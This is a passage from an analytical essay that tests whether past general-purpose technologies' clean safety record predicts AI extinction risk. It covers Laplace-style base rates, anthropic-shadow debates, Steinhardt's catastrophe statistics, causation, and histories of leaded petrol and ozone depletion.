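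Freitas-Groff calls these figures naive and suggests treating them as upper bounds, because they start from a prior with a mean of 50% and leave out all other evidence, such as humanity's existence for hundreds of thousands of years. His 99% bounds are even more clearly too high to use as estimates. For comparison, he averaged published figures for specific threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons, and got a 50-year risk of about 0.005%.

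His complaint about the 50% starting point is convincing. Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence, because for nearly all of that time there were no threatening inventions to survive. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate from 200,000 years of survival that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. But they add that nobody can offer a similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological war. The long record shows that humans are hard to wipe out by natural means, which is some reason to lower the estimate of the risk from inventions, but we can't tell from it by how much.

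Freitas-Groff gave past inventions far less weight than two of his other classes, newly intelligent species and known extinction threats. His starting estimate of the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined all his classes. He did not estimate disempowerment separately, but thought that existential risk, which includes it, should be higher than the risk of extinction.

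### Independence

All of these formulas require the conditions listed in O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract on the rule of three: each case has only two possible outcomes, the cases are independent, and the probability stays constant. General-purpose technologies meet the first condition if the only question is whether humanity went extinct, though harms such as pollution or war would be harder to sort into two outcomes. The technologies are not independent of one another, and the probability may well not be constant.

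The internet needs computers, and computers need electricity. Once we know that electricity and computers did not destroy humanity, we learn less from the internet's safety than from the safety of an unrelated technology. One simple correction is to merge the overlapping entries, which leaves 19 and raises Laplace's estimate only from 3.8% to 4.8%.

The overlap could be much more serious if all 24 technologies were safe for the same reason. Suppose none of them caused extinction because none could kill people on every continent at once. Their record would then be a good guide only to technologies with the same limit. The formulas treat each case as independent evidence, so they can't detect a common cause. A forecaster has to look for one by asking why each technology was safe.

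### Years of use

Counting technologies assumes that each one poses its risk only once. But some risks build up with use. A nuclear arsenal could cause a catastrophe in any year that it exists, so fifty years of safety are better evidence of low risk than five. If technologies are like this, the forecaster should count years instead of technologies.

Laplace's rule can give different answers when the same record is divided into different units of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* with an imaginary region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One seismologist counts this as a single quiet decade and gets a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Her assistant counts ten quiet years and gets 52%. By choosing different units, they have unintentionally chosen different priors. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that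 gives the same answer in any unit. After a time T with no events, the probability of at least one event in the next t years is t/(T+t), which gives a 50% chance of an earthquake in the next decade.

This formula depends heavily on the oldest entries when applied to technologies. Electricity has been in wide use for roughly 130 years, computers for 75 and the internet for 35, for a total of 240 years. For the first 50 years of a new technology, the formula gives a probability of 50/290, or 17%. Adding the domestication of plants, with about 10,000 years of use, reduces this to 0.5%. A long history of growing crops probably shouldn't lower an estimate of AI risk that much. The 17% isn't very reliable either, since Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula exaggerates the risk when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait before the event.

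The newest technologies have also had little time to cause harm. Lean production, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology each count as a full case among the 24, although biotechnology could easily still cause a disaster. Leaving out all four as untested raises Laplace's estimate from 3.8% to 4.5%. The change is small only because the formula weights every technology equally, so the internet counts no more than bronze. A forecaster who thinks that recent technologies are the best guide to AI would be relying most on the cases that have been tested least.

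### A changing level of risk

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He believed that the sun had risen 1,826,213 times, which gave a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it would not rise tomorrow. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he immediately added that this applies only to someone who knows nothing about why the sun rises. The same work shows that if people ignore this warning, the rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance. The old man looks safer because he has already survived more years.

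Like the old man, technology could have a long record of survival and a rising level of risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that some of the most destructive technologies are recent, and they expect future ones to pose catastrophic risks as well. In 2024, for example, leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all existing life, because they might bypass the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The wheel and the water mill had no comparable way of killing everyone, so we can learn little from their safety about technologies that do. If only the eight entries from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries are similar enough to AI to count, Laplace's estimate rises to 10% and the Jeffreys estimate to 5.6%.

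The risk could also fall over time, since richer societies with better science can spot some dangers earlier. Astronomers, for instance, have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across. But modern societies depend on complicated systems that can fail together. We can't tell from the record which effect is stronger, because it would contain no extinctions either way.

A record with no extinctions still puts an upper bound on the average risk, even if the risk changes over time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues extend their calculation to this case, where the bound applies to the average over the whole period. But that average can be low even if the recent risk is high. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction in every year since 1945 would add only about 1 in 2.5 million to the annual average over 200,000 years, far too little to conflict with their bound. The list of 24 technologies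 has the same weakness. If the first 23 carried no risk of extinction and the last carried a risk of 50%, the average would be about 2%, well below the upper bound of 11.7%, and there would still be a 50% chance of a record with no extinctions.

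## What survivors can learn from their own survival

A doctor can record a patient's death from a drug, but nobody could record human extinction. Suppose each of 24 technologies had a 10% chance of ending humanity. Of 100 worlds that tried to develop them all, about 8 would survive (0.9^24 ≈ 0.08). People in those eight worlds would see that no technology had ended humanity, and so would people in worlds where the technologies had never been dangerous. This distortion, called observation selection, arises because only survivors can look back. It suggests a serious objection to the base-rate argument. Premise 2 would look true to us however dangerous technology had been, so perhaps we can learn nothing from it.

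### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made this objection about natural disasters. The "shadow" is the set of possible histories that nobody could find in their own past, because the disasters in them would have left no observers.

Their example is a supervolcano with a 50% chance of erupting in a given million years, where humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Among 1,000 planets in this position, the volcano erupts on 500, killing everyone on 450 of them and leaving survivors on 50. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that makes 550 inhabited planets, of which one in eleven has an eruption in its past. Survivors who used this frequency as their estimate would put the risk at about 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

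If P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. If the same reasoning applies to inventions, a list of 24 technologies, none of which caused extinction, provides no evidence about extinction risk.

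### Why survival is still evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation uses the number of eruptions the survivors have had but ignores the fact that they survived. Survival is more likely where eruptions are rare, so it should lower their estimate of the risk. Given that they survived, a low count of eruptions should then raise the estimate, for the reason Ćirković and colleagues describe. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so over a long record the observed frequency is a good estimate of the risk.

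The same reasoning works for the 24 technologies. If each technology carries a 10% risk of extinction in 100 dangerous worlds and a 0.01% risk in 100 safe ones, about 8 of the dangerous worlds and nearly all of the safe ones survive. A survivor who initially thought both kinds of world equally likely should now think there is about a 7% chance that hers is dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without any correction for observation selection.

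Toby Crisford's post *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the cancellation easier to see with an imaginary planet where a disaster never kills everyone but sometimes turns the sky permanently green. Once people there have counted their past disasters, the colour of the sky gives them no further evidence about how often disasters happen. This is true even for people who still have a blue sky, who might worry that their history is misleading because they have had fewer disasters than average.

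The real case differs because nobody is alive under the green sky. Crisford tests whether this matters with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If she could learn nothing from surviving, she would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch do so about one time in a thousand. Someone who refuses to learn from her own survival will make much worse decisions.

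Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on the method used. By the ordinary calculation, humanity's 200,000 years of survival support an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who based their bound on natural risk on this record, also tried correcting for observation selection. In the most extreme case, where a species needs the full 200,000 years before it can study its own past, the record supports both risks equally after the correction. Thomas objects that the correction assumes humans lasted long enough to study their past, which is itself part of the evidence.

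### What each side assumes

The dispute depends partly on self-location, or what a person should infer from being one particular observer among all those who might exist. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) sets out the two best-known rules for such inferences. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if she were a random pick from a population of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is evidence for hypotheses that make it more likely, which in practice favours worlds with more people.

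The self-indication assumption gives a quick argument that survival is evidence of safety. Safer worlds contain more observers, so an observer should expect to be in one. Thomas does not rely on this argument. He assumes that people should normally match their confidence in an event to its known chance, without first asking how many people each outcome would leave alive. He also imagines an Earthling, Jack, and a Martian, Jill, who knows everything Jack knows about Earth's history. Jill could obviously treat Earth's survival as evidence of low risk. Jack knows only one thing that Jill doesn't, that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate.

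Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* tests both rules on a simplified Cold War. Humanity has a 99% chance of extinction in a high-risk world and a 10% chance in a low-risk one, and the two kinds of world are equally common. A billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Someone using the self-indication assumption starts out slightly more hopeful than someone using the other rule, because high-risk worlds have fewer people on average, but learns less from surviving. Under both rules, people alive after the Cold War should put the odds that their world was low-risk at 90 to 1.

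Defenders of the anthropic shadow therefore need a stronger assumption, and Crisford finds two that would work. One is that a person's existence is never evidence of anything, which leads to the bad choice of gun. The other is that there are a great many inhabited planets, and that each person should think of herself as a random draw from only the observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. With so many planets, somebody would be alive at that point however high the risk was, so being alive would not be surprising. But it's hard to say why she should compare herself only with that group. If she includes people who live at other times, her planet's survival is again evidence about the risk.

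Including them also raises the doomsday argument, according to which we should expect a short future because we would be unusually early in a long one. The two rules give different answers here, so self-location could still affect a forecast about AI. But they differ on how many people will live in the future, and the list of past technologies has no bearing on that question.

Thomas's argument about extinction is the stronger one, so a forecaster can apply the base-rate formulas to the record without a special correction. The record therefore counts as evidence, though it is still weak evidence against small risks.

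### Hindsight in the label

The list of general-purpose technologies has a more ordinary selection problem. Economists usually call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread successfully for decades. Factories had been using electricity for about a century before economists coined the term. An invention that wrecked the society that adopted it, or that governments banned early, would not have spread far enough to qualify.

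In an example from Thomas, David looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet, because he chose people who were still alive. If he had picked the ten at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, he would have good evidence. The economists who compiled the list of 24 similarly chose most of the technologies after they had spread, although they included nanotechnology before it had.

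Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because these industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs were probably too specialised to count as a general-purpose technology, but a more versatile technology could be phased out for similar reasons, and it would then be missing from the list of general-purpose technologies.

This kind of selection can't have left out an invention that caused human extinction, because no economists would have survived to write the list. It could have left out technologies that caused smaller catastrophes, and ones that would have gone on to do far worse if nobody had stopped them. AI also differs from the technologies on the list in that people are calling it general-purpose while it is still spreading, so comparing it with electricity is a little like comparing a twenty-year-old with David's centenarians.

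A defender of the base-rate argument could fairly count a ban as good news, because it shows that people can recognise a dangerous technology and give it up. But the safety then comes from the ban, so it would extend to AI only if governments were willing and able to impose another one.

### The urn of inventions

Even a perfectly representative record would cover only the inventions people have made so far. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't un-invent a technology, so they can't put a ball back in the urn.

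Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main example. Making a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Anyone angry or deluded enough could then have destroyed a city, and nobody could have removed glass and metal from the world. Physicists did not know in advance that bombs would be hard to make.

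Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954, scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom suggests we were lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

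A run of harmless draws can be weak evidence about the rest of the urn. Suppose an urn holds 1,000 balls, with a 50% chance that exactly one is black and a 50% chance that none is. After 24 harmless draws, the chance that there is a black ball falls only to 49.4%. The draws would be strong evidence only against an urn with many black balls.

The same arithmetic counts against the claim that humanity has been lucky, in the sense that past draws were very risky, because a clean record is more likely if the danger was low. The case for luck therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as the physics of the bomb. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

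In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok agrees that statistics can't settle the matter until someone draws a black ball or the urn is empty. But he objects to treating the draws as independent, because some inventions protect against others. Better vaccines would make an engineered virus less dangerous, and if they came first, the virus might never be a black ball. He concludes that faster progress can reduce risk by shortening the wait between a dangerous invention and the protection against it. Bostrom had already allowed for some of this in his paper. He suggests imagining strings between the balls, so that drawing one invention pulls out others, and says that protective technologies should ideally arrive before the dangers they protect against.

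But a protection has to be deployed as well as invented. Someone might need to release a virus only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Even if both came out of the urn on the same day, the virus could still cause a catastrophe before the vaccine reached enough people. If Tabarrok defines an antidote as a technology cheap and fast enough to work in time, it is much harder to believe that every dangerous invention has one. Bostrom thinks there may never be one for nuclear weapons.

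If the draws do depend on one another, past technologies may have been safe partly because something protected people from them. Their record would then be a good guide to AI only if people got comparable protection against AI in time.

### Lesser disasters and near misses

Forecasters can avoid most of the problem of observation selection by studying events that leave plenty of witnesses. Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, their correction almost disappears for such events. If humanity's chance of surviving a disaster is 99% instead of 10%, the correction factor in their example falls from 5.5 to about 1.005. Historians can count industrial accidents, famines and wars without worrying that the worst-hit worlds are missing from the sample. Disempowerment would often leave witnesses too, because people who had lost control of their future could still be alive to notice.

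*We Live in the Luckiest Timeline*, a LessWrong post, argues that we see a peaceful Cold War because we don't exist in the worlds that nuclear war destroyed. One commenter replied that even an all-out war would have killed at most about a quarter of the world's population. If that is right, most people would have lived to record such a war, so its absence is ordinary evidence that the risk was lower than it might have been.

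Near misses add information that a count of catastrophes leaves out, but someone has to judge how close each one came to catastrophe. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a set of near misses, that nuclear war between the superpowers was more likely than not. But he also notes that the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk was always very low.

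*Nuclear War Anthropics* discusses what estimates of the risk from individual near misses imply when combined. If ten incidents each had a 25% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be under 6%. One possible explanation for the absence of war is observation selection, meaning that people could not observe a world in which war had killed them. But if most people would have survived a war, it is more likely that some of the 25% figures are too high. Secrecy, however, makes the record understate the number of near misses, since many Cold War incidents became public only when governments opened their archives.

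## When a technology counts as the cause of a catastrophe

Historians can estimate how many people died in a war, a famine or an epidemic. To turn those estimates into a record of technology, someone has to decide which of the deaths a technology caused. A technology can contribute to a disaster in three ways:

1. It is a direct cause if its ordinary working does the harm. Smoke from a coal-fired power station damages the lungs of people nearby even when everything runs as designed.
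2. It is a necessary condition if harm on that scale could not have happened without it. Traders could not have carried millions of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic without ocean-going ships.
3. It is an amplifier if the harm has another cause and the technology makes it larger, faster or more likely. Trains and steamships did not create the influenza of 1918, but they helped it spread around the world within months.

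The claim that no technology has caused a mass-death catastrophe is easiest to defend if only direct causes count, but it still holds if malfunctions also count. *Technological Disasters* (2022), by CRED, the research centre behind the disaster database EM-DAT, reports 166,068 deaths from technological disasters between 2000 and 2021. The failure of the Banqiao Dam and dozens of others in China in 1975 killed between 26,000 and 240,000 people, far fewer than the 40 million or so who then made up one percent of humanity.

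These totals are small partly because they exclude war and steady harms. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* restricts technological disasters to unintentional accidents and excludes conflict, so deaths from a bomb that explodes by accident in a factory count, but deaths from an air force bombing a city don't. Disaster lists record events, so they also miss harms that continue year after year. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year. Air pollution kills several times as many, which over ten years comes close to 1% of humanity, though some of the pollution comes from cooking fires and not from engines or power stations.

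### Steinhardt's count

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) studied how often mass death happens, whatever the cause. He combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He left out genocides because the figures for wars often already include their victims, and technological disasters because their death tolls were much smaller.

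This gave him 85 events that had each killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% within a decade. He counted 5 wars, 8 famines and 4 epidemics among the 17. His draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, names them all, but its table has 4 wars and 5 epidemics.

| Type | Events, with the share of humanity killed |
|---|---|
| Epidemics | Black Death (27.2%), Plague of Justinian (14.9%), influenza of 1918–1920 (2.2%), cocoliztli in Mexico, 1545–1548 (1.7%), smallpox in Mexico, 1519–1520 (1.3%) |
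| Wars | An Lushan Rebellion in China, 755–763 (4.6%), Second World War (3.1%), First World War (1.1%), Qin's wars of unification in China, 230–221 BC (1.0%) |
| Famines | Europe, 1315–1317 (1.7%), Deccan in India, 1630–1632 (1.4%), China, 1333–1337 (1.3%), China, 1907–1911 (1.3%), Bengal, 1769–1773 (1.2%), India, China, Brazil and elsewhere, 1876–1879 (1.2%), India, 1783–1784 (1.2%), India, 1789–1793 (1.2%) |

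The ten-year limit excludes slower disasters. The Mongol conquests, the European colonisation of the Americas and the Taiping Rebellion in China each killed more than 2% of humanity by the figures in Steinhardt's notes, but all took longer than a decade.

Eleven of the 17 events happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that kill 10% of humanity, Steinhardt gives a rate of about 0.2% a year, or 5% over the next 25 years. He extrapolated this second rate because the only two events that deadly happened before 1500. Among events that kill more than 1% of humanity, he found that frequency falls roughly in proportion to size, so events ten times as deadly should be a tenth as common. Counting the two deadliest events over the roughly 2,250 years the list covers would give a rate of about 0.1% a year.

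The list contains no events after 1945. If the risk were 2% a year, the chance of going 78 years without one would be about 21%, so the gap is only weak evidence that the risk has fallen. The gap also depends on the disputed death toll of China's famine of 1959–1961. Estimates run from 15 to 55 million, and the threshold of 1% of humanity was then about 30 million.

Steinhardt then looked for common causes of these catastrophes and of a second reference class, the extinctions of other species. The recurring drivers were natural events that were very large from the start, such as changes in climate; self-replicating organisms that their victims had not adapted to, including new diseases and invasive predators; coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power; political repression; and the after-effects of earlier catastrophes. Technology was seldom "a direct culprit" in human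 catastrophes, though he thought it probably contributed to the extinction of other species by making people better hunters and helping them destroy habitats.

He argues that AI shares several of these properties. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and developers could probably train AI systems to coordinate in far larger groups than people can. It might also cause political unrest by putting people out of work. He counts the clean record of earlier technologies as a reason to lower the estimate for AI, and adds that AI could help to prevent famines or make societies richer and calmer. But he says that many technologies have such benefits, while almost none can copy themselves and coordinate. He personally expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity within 25 years.

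This is a better use of history than asking only whether a new thing is a technology. Still, Steinhardt shows only that many catastrophes involved self-replicators or coordinated groups. A forecaster would need to know how often such things do great harm, and nobody has counted the harmless ones. Most microbes are harmless, and he notes that most predators never drive their prey to extinction. The 10 points are therefore his judgment about AI, informed by the list but not calculated from it.

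### Wars and their weapons

Steinhardt concludes that technology was seldom the direct cause of a catastrophe, and that no technology has caused one at the 1% level. The second claim follows from the list only if each disaster must be listed under a single cause. He stresses that many of these disasters had several causes. In the leading account of the Black Death, for example, a changing climate pushed rodents towards towns, and famine had already weakened the people they infected. But the list puts the world wars under war and leaves out the weapons, engines and railways behind them.

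The First World War killed about 20 million people, when 1% of humanity was 18.2 million. If modern technology caused even 1.8 million of those deaths, or 9%, the war would not have reached the 1% threshold without it. It's hard to believe that technology contributed less. For the Second World War, which killed 70 million people against a threshold of 22.7 million, technology would have to account for about two-thirds of the deaths. Whether it did is much harder to judge, because on Steinhardt's figures the An Lushan Rebellion killed a larger share of humanity than the Second World War, more than nine centuries before the first working steam engine. However, the rebellion's armies had horses and iron weapons, and domesticated animals and iron are both among the 24 general-purpose technologies.

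The three-masted ship is also on that list of general-purpose technologies. The smallpox that the Spanish brought to Mexico killed 1.3% of humanity, and the Spanish could hardly have arrived without ocean-going ships. So if necessary conditions count as causes, general-purpose technologies have already caused mass-death catastrophes.

But necessary conditions are too easy to find. Farming was a necessary condition of all eight famines, because without the domestication of plants, hundreds of millions of people would never have existed and depended on a harvest. A test that counts farming as a cause of every famine is no help in identifying dangerous technologies.

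*Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton 1992) examines H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's account of how people ordinarily separate causes from background conditions. On this account, a cause must be a deliberate act or something abnormal. A house fire needs oxygen as well as an arsonist, but people call only the arson a cause because oxygen is always there. What seems abnormal depends on who is asking. An Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought, while a world food authority blames the government for failing to store grain. By this standard, farming is only a background condition of famine, but engines and explosives are also only background conditions of war once every army has them.

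A later deliberate act can also displace an earlier cause. If one man drops a lighted cigarette in the bracken and another pours petrol on the dying flames, the second man caused the forest fire. This is probably why people blame wars on governments and not on machines, because the decision to fight comes after the invention. Steinhardt doesn't apply this reasoning consistently. He allows that technology could be the direct cause of the catastrophe in a nuclear war, which would presumably also start with somebody's decision. This reasoning also wouldn't rule out an AI system as the cause if it did harm that nobody had chosen.

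Hart and Honoré made an exception for opportunities that people are known to exploit. Someone who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York, for example, has helped cause its theft. The exception seems to fit many general-purpose technologies, because armies have regularly adopted useful inventions. Lipton thinks the account still excludes too many causes. In one of Hart and Honoré's cases, someone negligently leaves a lift shaft open, and a boy posing as the lift operator invites a victim to step in. Lipton says we would blame the boy but might still call the open shaft a cause.

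The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes between using causes to assign responsibility and using them to predict. Forecasters do the latter, and for prediction the whole set of conditions matters. A general who orders a bombardment may deserve all the blame for it, but how many people die when future generals give such orders will depend partly on what weapons they have.

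For this purpose, it is probably most useful to ask whether a technology was an amplifier, meaning that it made mass death more likely or raised the number of deaths. Some legal theorists similarly ask whether a factor substantially raised the probability of the harm. Suppose someone wrongfully delays an airline passenger, who takes a later flight and dies when it crashes. The passenger would have lived without the delay, but the delay did not make a crash more likely. For a technology, the answer will usually be a matter of degree, and often a guess, because nobody can observe how the First World War would have gone without railways. But the usual version of the argument considers only whether a technology directly caused catastrophes, so it can overlook one that made them more likely or more deadly.

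### Credit and blame

Even after choosing a relation, a forecaster has to decide how broadly to describe the technology. If they always credit benefits to the broad technology and blame harms on a particular product, no general-purpose technology can have a bad record. For much of the twentieth century, for example, oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and the lead poisoned people. It's natural to credit cheap travel to the internal combustion engine, which is among the 24, and to blame the poisoning on the additive, which isn't. With refrigerators, it's natural to credit electricity for keeping food fresh and to blame the refrigerant CFCs for damaging the ozone layer.

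Someone in 1900 who wanted to predict the effects of the engine could not have known which additives were coming. The useful question would have been how often a widely adopted technology brings a poisonous product with it, and answering that requires counting the harm from leaded petrol against the engine. There is also a reasonable case for blaming the additive instead, since governments banned leaded petrol and people kept driving. The same choice will come up with AI. If someone used a chatbot to design a pathogen, it would be easy to file the deaths under biotechnology, even though AI gets the credit for AlphaFold's protein structures.

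A forecaster also has to decide whether to subtract the lives a technology saves from the deaths it causes. Synthetic fertiliser is a difficult case. The Haber–Bosch process combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, most of which goes into fertiliser. Erisman et al. (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimate that fertiliser made this way was feeding 48% of the world's population by 2008, even allowing for other improvements farmers would have made without it. Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* gives a similar figure of 3.8 billion people, or half of humanity.

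Fertiliser also kills people, because ammonia escapes from fields and manure and helps form fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. *Mitigation potential of global ammonia emissions and related health impacts* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2021) links 61,000 early deaths in 2012 to ammonia emitted in producing goods for export, which was about a quarter of all farm ammonia. Growing crops accounted for 25,000 of those deaths. Ammonia synthesis also supplies explosives, which Erisman et al. link to 100 to 150 million deaths in twentieth-century wars.

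Synthetic nitrogen feeds billions of people, but that doesn't mean it saved billions from death. Without it, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017), several billion people would have died early or never been born. If the population had simply grown more slowly, there would be far fewer saved lives to subtract from the deaths the technology caused. Nobody knows how many people would fall into each group, because that depends on a history that didn't happen, including how much more food farmers could have grown with manure and nitrogen-fixing crops such as beans. Our World in Data doubts that these could have come close to filling the gap. Erisman et al. call it "questionable" how far the consequences of the process have been beneficial on balance.

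Dependence on fertiliser is a danger to people alive now. Mingolla and Rosa (2025), in *Low-carbon ammonia production is essential for resilient and sustainable agriculture*, estimate that 1.8 billion people rely on imports of fertiliser or of the natural gas used to make it, so a long interruption in supply could cause a famine. Feeding more people with fertiliser makes its record look better but also increases the number at risk if the supply were interrupted.

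Net deaths matter when deciding whether to adopt a technology, but estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires counting gross deaths, because an event that kills 1% of humanity is a catastrophe even if the same technology has saved more people elsewhere. Longer and richer lives therefore don't rule out disasters caused by technology. Average life expectancy around the world rose by more than ten years between 1900 and 1950, even though two wars killed about 90 million people in that period.

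## Climate change, ozone depletion and leaded fuel

Steinhardt's list of mass deaths covers wars, famines and epidemics, but not leaded petrol, ozone depletion or climate change. Their harms built up over decades from products that mostly worked as their makers intended. These cases are also useful beyond their death tolls, because historians can trace how long people took to discover that a technology was hurting them and then to respond.

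### Leaded petrol

In a petrol engine under load, some of the fuel can explode before the flame reaches it, so the engine knocks and loses power. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a small amount of tetraethyl lead to the fuel stopped the knocking. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The lead left the exhaust as fine particles, which people breathed in or swallowed with dust. Lead harms children's developing brains, and in adults it raises blood pressure and damages the heart and arteries.

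The first warnings came almost at once. Midgley had lead poisoning by early 1923, and in October 1924 five men who made the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General the next year, doctors argued over whether exhaust could poison the public. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before anyone noticed. A government committee then examined drivers and garage workers for some months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next forty years.

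Governments began to act against leaded petrol in the 1970s, and in the United States smog was a major reason. Carmakers were about to fit catalytic converters to clean up exhaust, and lead ruins the converters, so regulators made filling stations sell unleaded petrol. Regulators then cut the lead in the remaining petrol to protect health. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

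McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, combined blood tests, census data and records of leaded petrol use to estimate how much the lead harmed Americans. More than 170 million people alive in 2015 had been exposed as small children to lead levels above the official threshold for harm at the time. The estimated total loss was 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 per person. Nobody could detect a loss that small in a single child, which helps to explain why the harm went on for so long.

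Estimates of deaths from lead usually cover every source, not only petrol. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), in *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults*, attribute 5.5 million deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2019 to lead, along with a loss of 765 million IQ points among children under five. By then almost every country had banned leaded petrol. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that tests on 5,000 samples of food and consumer goods from 25 developing countries found high rates of lead contamination in pots, ceramics, paint, cosmetics and toys. Larsen said researchers were "still a little in the dark" about how much each source contributes. Some of those who died had also breathed exhaust for decades, and bones release stored lead for years, so nobody can cleanly separate the share due to petrol.

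The total is also disputed. The Global Burden of Disease study attributes only about 850,000 deaths to lead in the same year. The American radio station WYSO (2023) reports that this figure covers deaths from high blood pressure due to lead, which Larsen and Sánchez-Triana consider a small part of the damage. Many countries also have no measurements of lead in blood, according to the medical news site MDedge. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that removing lead from petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. This number is better for judging the engine and its fuel, though it also comes from a model.

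### The ozone layer

Midgley's other famous invention was meant to make refrigerators safer. As Kemifokus (2009), a Danish chemistry magazine, recounts, he developed CFCs in 1930 to replace ammonia, a toxic refrigerant. CFCs are non-toxic and extremely stable. Because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, they drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. There they destroy ozone in three steps:

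1. Ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide.
3. The chlorine monoxide loses its oxygen in a further reaction, and the freed chlorine atom attacks another ozone molecule.

A single chlorine atom can go round this loop thousands of times. Nitrogen compounds normally slow the loop by locking chlorine into inactive forms. But in the Antarctic winter, the air gets so cold that nitric acid freezes into cloud particles, which removes this protection. Reactions on the particles' surfaces also turn the inactive chlorine into a form that sunlight can split when it returns in spring. Paul Crutzen, a chemist who helped to work this out, explains in *Paul J. Crutzen* (Crutzen and Brauch, 2016) that ozone loss then rises with the square of the amount of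 chlorine monoxide, so doubling that amount destroys ozone four times as fast.

James Lovelock measured CFCs over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, using a detector he had invented, and wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". The chemist Sherwood Rowland wondered where they ended up. As he recalls in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), nearly all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the air. He and Mario Molina published their warning about the threat CFCs posed to ozone in 1974, 44 years after Midgley invented them. That September, Crutzen presented a model in which continued CFC use at 1974 rates could destroy up to about 40% of the ozone 40 kilometres up.

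In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had been falling by more than 3% a year since the late 1970s. The 1974 warning had been right about chlorine, but nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica. Farman's group found it because they had kept measuring ozone there since the late 1950s. Crutzen thought that without those measurements governments might have felt much less urgency about a treaty.

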